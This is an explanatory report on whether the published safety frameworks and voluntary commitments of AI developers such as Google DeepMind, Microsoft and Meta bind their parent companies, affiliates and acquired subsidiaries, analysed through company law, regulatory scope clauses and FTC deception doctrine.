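# Whether an AI lab's safety framework binds its parent company, sister divisions and acquired units

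## Corporate groups, safety frameworks and what it means to be bound

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for testing its most capable AI models for severe risks and for deciding whether to develop them further or release them. Several developers with such frameworks are part of larger corporate groups: Google DeepMind within Google and Alphabet, Meta Superintelligence Labs within Meta, Microsoft AI within Microsoft, and xAI within SpaceX. In such groups, the people who train a model are often not the people who sell it.

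Suppose a research lab promises to test each new model, before release, for how much it would help someone build a biological weapon. A product team elsewhere in the corporate group, which made no such promise, then trains the finished model further on code and ships it to customers under another name. Whether the lab's promise still covers that release depends on which legal entity made it and what kind of force such a promise has.

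### What a framework contains

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. Sixteen companies later agreed at the AI Seoul Summit to evaluate their models for severe risks and mitigate them, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already published detailed policies. METR counted twelve companies with such policies in a later edition.

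Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has all the usual parts. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, is the fourth version that Google DeepMind lists on its website since May 2024. It centres on a list of capability thresholds, which Google calls Critical Capability Levels. To set one, staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. The threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for instance, is reached when a model gives actors with low to medium resources enough extra help to increase expected harm at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Other thresholds cover cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and the automation of AI research. The 2026 version adds a lower tier for harm that would be significant but not severe.

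Evaluations then show how close a model is to a threshold. Google commits to fully assessing a new frontier model before first deploying it externally, except in low-risk cases such as deployment to a small number of trusted testers. It requires a new assessment of a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and the gain could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

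If a model gets too close, Google applies mitigations. Security measures protect the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy, from theft and tampering. Deployment measures limit what users can get out of the model by training it to refuse requests, monitoring its use, verifying users and closing accounts.

The release decision comes last. A model that has reached a threshold goes to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. For a critical threshold, that body also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is low enough. For misuse risks, Google requires deployment measures only for external deployment. "External" is ambiguous within a corporate group, because a model passed to a sister company has left the company that built it without reaching the public.

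### Companies, divisions and affiliates

A company is a legal person, separate from its shareholders. It owns property, signs contracts and owes debts in its own name, and its shareholders, even when there is only one, do not ordinarily owe those debts. A parent is a company that controls another, normally by holding most of its voting shares, and the company it controls is its subsidiary. A parent whose main business is owning other companies is a holding company. Affiliates are companies connected by control, either because one controls the other or because both have the same parent, so two sister subsidiaries are affiliates of each other and of the parent.

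A division is a part of a single company. It may have a name, a budget, a chief executive and its own building, but it has no legal existence, and when its head signs something with proper authority, the company has signed. A division's promise is therefore the company's own promise. If the research division announces that no model will leave the company untested, and the sales division ships one untested, the same legal person has made the promise and broken it. (The company can still word the promise narrowly, so that it covers only what the research division itself releases.)

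A subsidiary's promise does not by itself bind its parent, and courts can be strict about this. The leading example is the Delaware Court of Chancery's decision in *Alliance Data Systems Corporation v. Blackstone Capital Partners V L.P.* (2009), which arose from a failed takeover. A fund controlled by the private equity firm Blackstone formed a company called Aladdin solely to buy Alliance Data Systems. According to the law firm Potter Anderson, Aladdin signed the merger agreement in May 2007, but neither the fund nor Blackstone did. Alliance owned a bank, so the purchase needed a federal banking regulator's approval, which Aladdin could not get. Alliance sued both Aladdin and the fund for a $170 million termination fee. The court refused to hold the fund liable. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2009), summarized the ruling as meaning that private equity investors take on no implied obligations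 to the company they are buying, only those the deal documents clearly and specifically set out. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision that June.

That was a negotiated contract between well-advised businesses, and a Delaware court still would not extend it to the owner that had created the signatory for that very deal. A safety framework published on a subsidiary's website is a much looser document, which makes it a weak basis for a claim against the parent.

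A parent can also elect a subsidiary's directors and, through them, have the subsidiary adopt whatever rules the parent has promised the group will follow. A subsidiary has no such power over its parent or sister companies, so its commitments don't extend beyond it unless the parent co-signs them, guarantees them or adopts the policy as its own.

### Alphabet, Google and DeepMind on paper

The group's listed parent is Alphabet Inc., a Delaware company. Alphabet's *Subsidiaries of the Registrant* (2026), which omits less significant subsidiaries, lists only Google LLC, XXVI Holdings Inc. and Alphabet Capital US LLC, so DeepMind does not appear. DeepMind is a separate British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, registered at Companies House under number 07386350. According to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, its direct and only owner is DeepMind Holdings Limited,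 another British company. Google LLC is an intermediate parent and Alphabet is the ultimate parent.

No company in this chain is called "Google DeepMind". The name dates from 2023, when teams from DeepMind and Google Brain, Google's in-house AI research group, combined. The directors of DeepMind Technologies described this as an "internal alignment of priorities" with no impact on the company's operations. A promise published under the name "Google DeepMind" must therefore belong to some other legal person, and it is important to identify which one.

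DeepMind Technologies Limited would be an odd company to bind on its own. It had two directors during 2024. Its workforce consists of employees of other Alphabet companies, according to DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, a statement on Alphabet's website. Its turnover of £1,325 million was payment from the rest of the group for research and development, and it paid about £1,012 million back to group companies for staff and related costs. If only this company promised not to release models without testing them, the promise would not cover the companies that put Gemini, Google's family of AI models, into products.

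Google LLC is more likely to be the company that made the promise. In the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI points out that the current text refers to "Google" where earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind". On that reading, every division of Google LLC is part of the company that made the promise.

Google Cloud and Google Services, which sell access to Gemini, are segments in Alphabet's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to the US securities regulator. Segments are categories for reporting financial results, so they are not legal persons either, and a segment need not match any one company or division. Google Cloud brought in $58.7 billion and Google Services $342.7 billion of the group's $402.8 billion in revenue. Alphabet reports the development of its general AI models outside both segments, as an "Alphabet-level"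 activity, even though all fifteen of its products with at least half a billion users run on Gemini. It also has businesses it counts as non-Google, including the driverless-car company Waymo and the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs. A promise by Google LLC would not bind those businesses merely because they share a parent with it.

### Four senses of "bound"

A statute applies to any company that fits its definition of who is covered, whatever the company has promised and even if no safety framework names it. In California the definition depends, roughly, on who trained the model, and in the EU on who places it on the market under its own name. Anthropic and OpenAI have published compliance documents for these laws that are separate from their voluntary frameworks, as the GovAI reviewer notes. Google appears to use one text for both purposes, so the same sentence may state a legal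 duty for one company and a voluntary policy for another.

Under contract law, a framework published on a website usually has no parties, so as a rule nobody can sue for its breach. A large customer could write the same tests into a purchase agreement, and the company that signed would then have to run them. Consumer-protection law applies even without an agreement. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices, so a company that advertises tests it does not run risks liability even though it promised them to nobody in particular. That risk falls first on the company that made the claim, but a sister company that repeats it in its own marketing takes on some of the risk too.

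A framework can also bind through internal authority, if someone can stop a launch and have the product team obey. This authority depends more on reporting lines than on share ownership. Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Alphabet and Google, and he needs no statute to halt a Gemini product. Authority below him is less clear. Google's framework does not name the deciding body, and the GovAI reviewer's main complaint about its governance section is that it does not say who is responsible for which decision, who can block a deployment, or what happens when teams disagree. A veto may well exist, but outsiders cannot check whether it extends to a product team in another part of the group.

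Reputation is another source of pressure, but it attaches to names the public knows. A disaster with a Gemini product would hurt Google whichever subsidiary had shipped it, while one at a small subsidiary with an unfamiliar brand might do its parent very little harm. Groups such as METR and GovAI add to this pressure by comparing frameworks and publishing what they find missing, though it still depends on outsiders finding out about a problem.

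A group can be bound in one of these senses but not in another. Aladdin had contractual duties but no authority over the fund that owned it. A chief executive with authority over every launch in a group may owe no outsider a duty to use that authority.

### The LabCo example

Four invented companies make these distinctions easier to test. All are affiliates, and LabCo has published a safety framework in its own name.

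| Company | Position | What it does | Operations used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParentCo | Parent; group revenue $50 billion a year | Owns the other three | None |
| LabCo | Subsidiary; revenue $200 million a year | Trains the original model | 3×10^26 |
| ProductCo | Sister subsidiary | Fine-tunes LabCo's model and ships it | 2×10^25 |
| BoughtCo | Newly acquired subsidiary | Distils LabCo's model into a small one | 4×10^24 |

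Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. "Operations" are the individual calculations performed during training, and their number is a rough measure of its scale. California counts a model as a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations. LabCo's model used three times that many. ProductCo's own training used a fifth of the threshold, which is a fifteenth of LabCo's total, and BoughtCo's used a twenty-fifth of the threshold. California also reserves its heavier duties for developers whose yearly revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. LabCo alone earns less than that, but the group's revenue is a hundred times that amount.

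Now suppose LabCo's framework requires a biological-risk evaluation before any external release, and ProductCo ships its version without one. ProductCo has broken no promise of its own, but if it describes the product on its sales page as "tested under LabCo's safety framework", it may have to answer for that claim. LabCo's safety staff could have refused to hand over the model or made the evaluation a condition of the licence between the two companies. Once ProductCo has the weights, though, only ParentCo can simply order it to stop. Customers who know the product uses LabCo's model will probably still blame LabCo.

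If ProductCo were a division of LabCo, LabCo would have broken its own rule by shipping an untested model, even though the weights, customers and risk would be the same.

BoughtCo is harder for LabCo to restrain because it may never hold LabCo's weights. Distillation needs only the model's outputs, and BoughtCo could collect those through the same interface that paying customers use. To keep any influence over the small model, LabCo would have to control who may query the large one and what they may do with its outputs.

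## Which company signs a voluntary commitment, and what the signature covers

Governments and international bodies have collected most voluntary AI safety commitments, usually as a single text with a list of company names. The lists use short names such as "Google", "Meta" or "xAI", which could mean a registered company, a brand or a whole corporate group. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is on none of the lists below.

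| Instrument | Names | Models covered | Affiliates |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier | No mention |
| White House commitments, September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability | Generative models more powerful overall than the signing company's own best | No mention |
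| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | North America: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI. Elsewhere: Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (UAE), Zhipu.ai (China) | General-purpose models and systems that match or exceed the most advanced | No mention |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, July 2025 | 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI; xAI for one chapter; Meta refused | Safety chapter: the signatory's general-purpose models with systemic risk | Each provider signs for itself |
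| Hiroshima process reports, April 2025 | "Google" and "Microsoft", each for its own report | No common threshold | Passing references to Alphabet subsidiaries (Google) and LinkedIn (Microsoft) |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Reported terms concern company controls and audits | Unclear |

### The scope clauses

Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), a law firm's summary, lists the companies that signed in both 2023 rounds. Among other things, they promised to have people attack new models to find dangerous behaviour, and to protect unreleased weights. Under the July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), any commitment that mentions particular models applies only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Its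 examples of that frontier included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2.

The word "current" is ambiguous. If the threshold stayed at the level of GPT-4, the clause covers nearly every major model released since. If the threshold rises with each new model, a developer that trails its rivals may never release a covered model, however dangerous its models become.

The September 2023 text of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* instead sets the threshold at the most advanced model of the company making the commitment, so coverage depends on who signs. Suppose BoughtCo, the newly acquired company in the LabCo example, signs and then distils a small model that is better than anything it has built before. The commitment covers that model, but it would not if LabCo had signed instead, because LabCo did not produce the model and already has a stronger one.

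The companies intended both sets of commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Neither text has a procedure for deciding when that has happened.

The signatories at Seoul went further, promising to publish safety frameworks and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) limits these promises to models and systems that match or exceed the most advanced. Read literally, that excludes a product version weaker than the best model on the market, even if the signatory made it from a frontier model.

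The names also vary between documents. The UK government's press release of the same day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists "Google / Google DeepMind", while the commitments list only "Google". Both documents list Microsoft separately from Inflection AI, a start-up that had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months earlier. The table shows the original sixteen names. The UK government added more in February 2025.

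The EU Code is backed by a statute, the AI Act, which imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models. A provider can show that it complies with the Act by signing the Code and following it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the person who signs must have enough authority to bind the provider, and the provider may withdraw at any time. The Commission focuses its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, while a provider that does not follow it has to explain how it complies by other means and may face more requests for information.

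The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) requires a framework that takes into account the models a signatory is developing, placing on the market or using, so internal use counts too. It also stresses cooperation with licensees and with companies that modify a signatory's models. Fine-tuning the model would therefore make a sister company someone the signatory works with, but not a signatory.

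xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta refused to sign at all and complained that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Euronews (2025) pointed out that Meta would still have to comply with the Act's obligations from 2 August 2025. The list itself changes: the European Commission had 28 full signatories on it in April 2026 and 21 by September, with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on both versions.

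Reports under the Hiroshima process, which the G7 countries began in 2023, are companies' answers to a questionnaire that the OECD publishes. They mostly describe practices rather than make promises, but they show how companies use their own names. Google (2025) describes a bug-bounty programme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws in the web properties of Google and of Alphabet subsidiaries. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) includes LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, among the services in which "we" have introduced labels for AI-generated content.

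The newest instrument, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary and has no legal force. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) lists the six companies that signed it with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes terms on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The committee has to belong to some company's board, which could be Alphabet's for Google and SpaceX's for xAI. A committee of the parent's board could oversee businesses that the signatory has no authority over.

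### Two readings of a group signature

When a group's main company signs, as Google, Microsoft and Meta have done, one can read the signature as covering everything the group ships. The Seoul commitments partly support this reading. They apply to "organisations", each with a home government in the country where it is headquartered, and that language suits a whole enterprise better than one company inside it. The July 2023 White House text likewise starts with companies' duty to make sure "their products" are safe. Signatories of the EU safety chapter accept that its terms should be interpreted in light of its aim, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Exempting subsidiaries would undermine that aim, because a group could avoid testing a model by releasing it through another of its companies.

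Some signatories also describe themselves in group-wide terms. Meta (2025) presents its AI work as that of a research lab and the product teams behind Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp in the framework it wrote in line with the Seoul commitments.

On the narrow reading, a signature covers only the company on the list and only the models within the scope clause. Company law supports this reading, as the Alliance Data case illustrates. Drafters who want to include affiliates can easily write them in, as Google did for its bug bounty. In its response to the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit, Meta (2023) repeated its commitment to protect unreleased weights only for frontier systems "as defined in the White House Commitments". A company may also be reluctant to sign if, on the broad reading, its signature will automatically cover every business it later buys.

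The narrow reading is the safer guide to what anyone could enforce, but the broad reading is probably closer to what the public expects, at least for products that carry the signatory's brand and for subsidiaries it controls. The broad reading is harder to defend for Alphabet's non-Google businesses, such as Waymo, because Alphabet has signed none of these commitments in its own name.

### Parents, brands and changes of name

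Suppose ParentCo, which trains no models itself, signs the Seoul commitments, and its subsidiary ProductCo ships an untested frontier model. If the commitments cover only models the signatory develops, ParentCo's signature covers nothing. Courts generally avoid interpreting a contract in a way that leaves it without effect, and common sense suggests reading a public promise the same way. The natural interpretation is that ParentCo promised to use its control over the companies it owns to meet the commitments. This argument is weaker for a parent such as Microsoft, which develops its own models, because its signature would cover those models even on the narrow reading. In either case, any breach is the parent's, because the subsidiary made no promise.

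If only LabCo signs and ParentCo sells the model, LabCo can point out that it released nothing. LabCo still has to assess the risks of its frontier models, including before deployment, because the Seoul commitments apply to development as well as release. But it can't stop its parent from selling the model anyway. The entry "Google / Google DeepMind" mostly avoids this problem, since the promise is probably Google LLC's under either name.

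A company remains the same legal person, with the same promises, when it changes its name or its shares are sold, though a new owner may order it to abandon a voluntary policy. In a merger under Delaware law, the surviving company takes on the debts and duties of the one that disappears. A buyer that acquires only assets usually does not take on the seller's obligations. However, these rules deal with enforceable obligations and offer little guidance on a pledge that no one could enforce. Public lists of signatories may not settle which company is committed either. The European Commission's list still included "xAI" in September 2026, when xAI was already part of SpaceX, but that entry is not evidence that SpaceX itself has signed.

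### When a broken promise becomes deception

The 2023 White House commitments had no enforcement mechanism (Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, 2023) and did not specify who would hold the companies accountable (PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, 2023). The most likely legal route to enforcing them in the United States is the ban on deceptive practices in Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act.

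Under its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC need not show that the company had a contract with anyone or intended to deceive.

The FTC has used this power for years against companies that broke their published privacy promises. It charged Facebook with telling users they could keep information private and then allowing others to see it. Facebook settled under an order that became final in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated that order. The FTC typically gets an order without a fine for a first deception, and can seek large penalties if the company then breaks the order. Such orders commonly apply to a company whether it acts directly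 or through a subsidiary or division, wording of a kind that the voluntary AI commitments lack.

An AI case could follow the same steps. If LabCo advertises that it tests every model for biological risk before release, then sells access to one it never tested, its claim is false. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and a business customer might well care about this one. A vaguer promise, such as "we aim to test", would be harder to prove false. A company could also argue that consumers never relied on a pledge it made to a government. The Seoul signatories also reserved the right to change their approach if they explain the change publicly, so a company that announces a new policy before acting on it is in a much better position than one that leaves the old promise on its website.

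The test depends on what reasonable consumers understand, so it can support the broad reading of a signature. Someone who buys a Google-branded AI service may reasonably assume that Google's commitments apply to it, whichever subsidiary bills them, but a Waymo passenger has much less reason to assume this.

In April 2014, while Facebook was buying WhatsApp, the director of the FTC's consumer-protection bureau warned both companies in a letter that WhatsApp had to keep its privacy promises after the purchase. If it did not, she wrote, both companies could be violating Section 5. No court has had to decide whether she was right about Facebook's liability. Individuals cannot sue under Section 5, although many state consumer-protection laws allow private claims.

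### Affiliates run as one business

Under the common enterprise doctrine, a court can hold affiliates jointly liable for deception if they operate as a single business. This is easier to show than the grounds for "piercing the corporate veil", where a court disregards a company's separate legal personality because its owners have abused it. Judges usually look for common control, shared offices and staff, mixed finances and joint advertising. They weigh these factors together, so the FTC does not have to prove every one.

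In *FTC v. Network Services Depot* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld joint liability for a group of companies that had sold internet kiosks through misleading claims about the business. The court agreed that the companies were a common enterprise because they pooled staff and money, had the same owners and managers, and worked together on the sales.

The FTC's case against the hotel group Wyndham is closer to an AI lab's situation. The FTC alleged that one Wyndham company had misled customers about its data security, and also sued the parent and two affiliates. In 2014 a federal judge in New Jersey let the claims against those three companies proceed on a common enterprise theory. The FTC had pointed to the companies' shared ownership, business functions, employees and offices. The case settled in 2015, before any court decided whether the facts supported the theory.

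No court appears to have applied the doctrine to an AI safety promise. Some facts about AI groups would help the FTC's case, such as DeepMind Technologies Limited's reliance on the rest of Alphabet for staff and revenue. But many of the successful cases involve small networks of companies set up to mislead consumers. Large groups share staff and services for ordinary reasons, and a court that treated such sharing as sufficient would expose most multinationals to joint liability.

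A successful common enterprise claim could make affiliates liable for LabCo's deception, but it would not change what LabCo promised. If LabCo claimed that every product built on its models had passed a biological-risk test, and ProductCo shipped one that had not, LabCo's claim would be false and a court might hold ProductCo and ParentCo liable as well. But if LabCo promised only to test the models it releases itself, ProductCo's launch would not break that promise, so there would be no deception for the affiliates to be liable for.

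## How far the published frameworks reach by their own wording

Suppose LabCo promises to test "our models" before any "external" release. Whether it has to test a model before giving it to ProductCo depends on what "our" and "external" mean, so the framework's own definitions are the first thing to check. Google, Microsoft and Meta use "we" throughout their frameworks, but none lists the companies or teams it includes. Readers have to infer this from how each company describes its models, staff and releases.

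### Google's framework and its publisher

The name attached to a framework is a poor guide to its scope. METR's list of twelve published policies puts those of Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia under each company's name, but puts Google's under Google DeepMind, which publishes the framework on its own website. However, the text of version 3.1 is about Google and does not mention Alphabet.

The wording of Google DeepMind's framework suits a policy for all of Google better than one for the lab alone. Google DeepMind relies on Google's common security infrastructure to protect model weights. The framework's most advanced threshold for AI research is a model that could do the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI capabilities" at about the same cost. The lab would have had little reason to mention teams in the rest of Google if it alone had adopted the framework.

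Google and Google DeepMind both treat the Frontier Safety Framework as their own. Google (2026) refers to "our latest Frontier Safety Framework" in a company-wide update on AI responsibility, and Google DeepMind (2025) also calls it "our" framework in a blog post later updated to cover version 3.1. These claims are compatible if the lab is part of the company, which is how Fortune (2025) described it when it reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a summary of how a developer built and tested a model. Google had promised governments that it would publish this kind of information. A Google DeepMind spokesperson answered for the company, saying that the model had been tested before release and that the card was coming.

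In practice, Google still does some of its assessments at the level of the lab. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies the lower tier of thresholds introduced in version 3.1, so version 3.1's approach was still in use in October 2026. One assessment in the report covers how far AI has automated AI research. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google describing this as automation "within Google DeepMind", although the framework's threshold refers to any team at Google. The difference may not matter much if nearly all of Google's work on improving AI happens in the lab, but it would if a product team elsewhere had automated its research faster.

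Google DeepMind's framework covers only "frontier AI models", which its glossary limits to those that show "significant generality", can do a wide range of tasks, and have reasoning and agentic abilities that "near or exceed those of other Google models". The word "other" implies that the model must itself be a Google model. Google Cloud also sells Anthropic's Claude models, and on this definition Google has not promised to test them under its framework, however capable they are.

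The comparison with other Google models also means the threshold for a frontier model rises as Google's models improve. A new model well below Google's best would not count, even if it would have been the world's most capable model two years earlier. Google says it may run a lighter check on such models to see whether they need a full assessment, but does not commit to doing so.

### Waymo and Isomorphic Labs as test cases

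Google defines external deployments as "model releases to entities outside of Google" and internal ones as releases "restricted to Google employees for internal use". Waymo and Isomorphic Labs are a good test of these definitions because Alphabet owns both but doesn't count either as part of Google.

Suppose Google lets Waymo's engineers use an unreleased Gemini model to write software for their cars. (In 2024 Waymo published research on EMMA, a driving model it built on Gemini.) If Waymo is outside Google, this is an external deployment, so Google first has to assess the model's dangerous capabilities or decide that the release is small and private enough to skip a full assessment. If the model has reached a misuse threshold, someone at Google also has to judge the remaining risk acceptable.

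If "Google" loosely means the whole Alphabet group, Waymo's engineers are internal users, and Google could give them the model without the safeguards it requires for external deployment. Once a model reaches the relevant threshold, Google also reviews internal uses that it considers high-risk, such as automating AI research, but Waymo's ordinary programming work would probably not count as high-risk.

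A broad definition of "Google" is not always safer. It would bind Waymo to the framework, but it would also make releasing a model to Waymo an internal matter. Under a narrow definition, the framework would not bind Waymo, but Google would have to treat it like any other outside organisation before giving it a model. Passengers are outside Google under either definition, so if Waymo offered them a Gemini assistant in its cars, that would be an external deployment.

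"Google" almost certainly includes at least some subsidiaries as well as the registered company, Google LLC. Otherwise, Google LLC would be making an external deployment whenever it shared a model with DeepMind Technologies Limited, the British affiliate that does much of its research. The most natural boundary is the one Alphabet draws between Google and its other businesses, which puts Waymo and Isomorphic outside. Google's reference to "Google employees" supports this reading, since people who work for Waymo would not normally call themselves that. But the two definitions leave a gap, because a contractor or an employee of a Google subsidiary may be neither a "Google employee" nor an outside entity.

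The stakes are higher for Isomorphic. Its chemists may have good reasons to ask questions that Google has trained its public models to refuse, so they might want a less restricted version of Gemini. According to the passages thezvi quotes, Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the company's threshold for help with biological weapons.

If a model had reached that threshold and Isomorphic was outside Google, Google would have to judge the risk of this release, and could count the small number of users in the release's favour. If Isomorphic was inside Google, Google would rely on its ordinary controls against misuse by staff. In the framework, Google DeepMind gives background checks and access restrictions as examples and considers such controls sufficient for now. It is unclear whether they apply to Isomorphic's staff.

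The framework is less likely to cover models that Waymo or Isomorphic build themselves. On the narrow reading, they aren't Google models. Even on the broad reading, a system that only drives cars or predicts how molecules bind would lack the "significant generality" that the glossary requires. Excluding a driving system for this reason is reasonable, but a specialised biology model could be dangerous without being general. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of its model documentation, is consistent with the narrow reading. It includes Gemini, the open Gemma models, robotics models and generators of images, music and video, but nothing from Waymo or Isomorphic. This is only weak evidence, since the index is not a list of the models the framework covers.

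### Microsoft as developer and as seller

Microsoft's February 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* is also a company document. In it, Microsoft promises an initial assessment of "any model that is in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws", citing the EU AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act as examples. The change log lists this link to regulation among the 2026 changes. The framework does not name Microsoft AI, the division that trains many of the company's own models.

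Because the framework's scope is tied to legislation, it stays up to date without a rewrite. If New York extended its law to smaller models, Microsoft's promise would extend to them too. Repealing or narrowing a law would likewise narrow the promise. Tying the scope to legislation also makes the framework less useful as a supplement to the law, since for most models Microsoft promises this assessment only where some law already regulates them.

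Read literally, the phrase "any model" means that Microsoft has promised to assess every frontier model it sells, including those it did not train. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service and its Copilot assistants, and it offers Anthropic's models in some of the same products. Several of these are frontier models under the laws that Microsoft names.

The wording of Microsoft's framework suggests that it covers models Microsoft builds, rather than finished models it receives from other companies. Microsoft runs the assessment during a model's first phase of training, again when that phase ends, after later training and before deployment. A company that receives a finished model cannot do the early rounds. Microsoft also introduces the process as one for "Microsoft's most advanced models", and an appendix says twice that the framework "governs first party frontier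 model development at Microsoft", where "first party" means built by Microsoft.

Microsoft's framework expressly covers another developer's model only when Microsoft fine-tunes it using more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Otherwise, a model from OpenAI or Anthropic falls under that developer's own framework and under Microsoft's broader AI governance programme, which covers everything Microsoft develops and deploys. Microsoft evaluates models and reduces their risks under that programme, but the specific promises in Microsoft's framework do not apply.

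Under its framework, Microsoft rates its own models as low, medium, high or critical risk. A model is high-risk for cyberattacks if it gives fairly unskilled people meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks. Microsoft promises to bring such a model's risk down to medium or low before deployment, and to pause development and deployment if it can't. If OpenAI released a model with the same abilities, nothing in the framework would prevent Microsoft from selling it.

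This division of labour is defensible because OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models, know them better than Microsoft does, and can change their behaviour through training. Repeating the full tests at each company that sells a model would be expensive and might find little. But the seller often chooses the model's tools and filters and decides who gets access, and those choices affect how dangerous the model is.

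The Seoul commitments, to which Microsoft traces its framework, also count against the narrow scope because they apply to frontier "systems" as well as models. A Copilot assistant built around an OpenAI model is arguably a Microsoft system, even though Microsoft did not train the model. If so, Microsoft promised more in Seoul than its framework covers. Microsoft could reply that its broader governance programme makes up the difference, but that programme applies to AI in general and is not built around the severe risks that the Seoul signatories had in mind.

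Microsoft does not define internal or external deployment. It needs those definitions less than Google does, because its first check begins during training, before deployment, and it repeats the check at least every six months. It also plans to share information about each model's performance and responsible use with "external system developers and deployers and teams at Microsoft building models", so internal product teams would receive much the same kind of guidance as outside customers.

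It is less clear whether Microsoft's framework covers its subsidiaries. The framework doesn't mention LinkedIn or GitHub, which are separate companies that Microsoft owns. If LinkedIn trained a frontier model, a regulator could apply the law to LinkedIn directly, but it would be debatable whether the model was developed "at Microsoft". Microsoft's report under the Hiroshima process included LinkedIn's services in what "we" do, so Microsoft would have difficulty arguing that LinkedIn's work was not its own.

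### Meta's research lab and its apps

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has the clearest definition of a covered model. Version 2, dated April 2026, defines "Frontier AI" as a "new or substantially modified highly capable general-purpose generative AI model" that Meta is "developing for deployment". Such a model also has to meet one of two tests:

- It is likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models, or than the most advanced models, in an area of catastrophic risk such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. A model also passes if it is likely to be at least as advanced as one that Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a catastrophe without safeguards.
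- Meta trained it with at least 10^26 operations, counting material later training such as fine-tuning. Meta may replace this number as standards change.

Neither test depends on which team built the model. Like the 2025 version, the framework names both Meta's research lab and its product teams as developers of its AI. It does not mention Meta Superintelligence Labs, but a model from there would be covered on the same terms as one from the WhatsApp team.

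The definition is broader than the one it replaced. Meta's first version covered only models more capable than the most advanced models in existence. If Meta's models had fallen behind its rivals', it could have kept releasing them without applying the framework. Now a model can qualify by improving on Meta's earlier models in one dangerous area, or through the amount of computation alone.

The computation test depends on who "we" refers to, because the threshold applies to models that "we trained". In the LabCo example, LabCo used 3×10^26 operations and ProductCo added 2×10^25 when it fine-tuned the model. If ParentCo adopted Meta's definition for the whole group, ProductCo's version would meet the test with a total of 3.2×10^26. If only ProductCo adopted it, only its own 2×10^25 operations would count. That is below the threshold, so the model would be covered only if it was capable enough.

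Meta's list of deployment types is also more detailed than Google's. In internal deployment, only "Meta personnel" can use the model, a looser term than "employees" that could include contractors. In limited deployment, Meta gives the finished model to a few vetted outsiders. In controlled deployment, it tries the model on a small percentage of product users before a wider launch. In a closed release, Meta puts the model widely into its products but keeps the weights private, and in an open release it publishes them.

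These categories mostly determine how the framework applies to Meta's apps. WhatsApp is a separate legal company within the group, but its users receive the model through a Meta product, so launching a model there is a closed release whichever subsidiary runs the service. The type of deployment determines which rules apply. For example, Meta promises a preliminary safety assessment before a controlled deployment only if the model is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than those it has tried or released before. Internal use also counts as deployment, and Meta promises to regularly assess its catastrophic risk, though not every rule in the framework applies to it.

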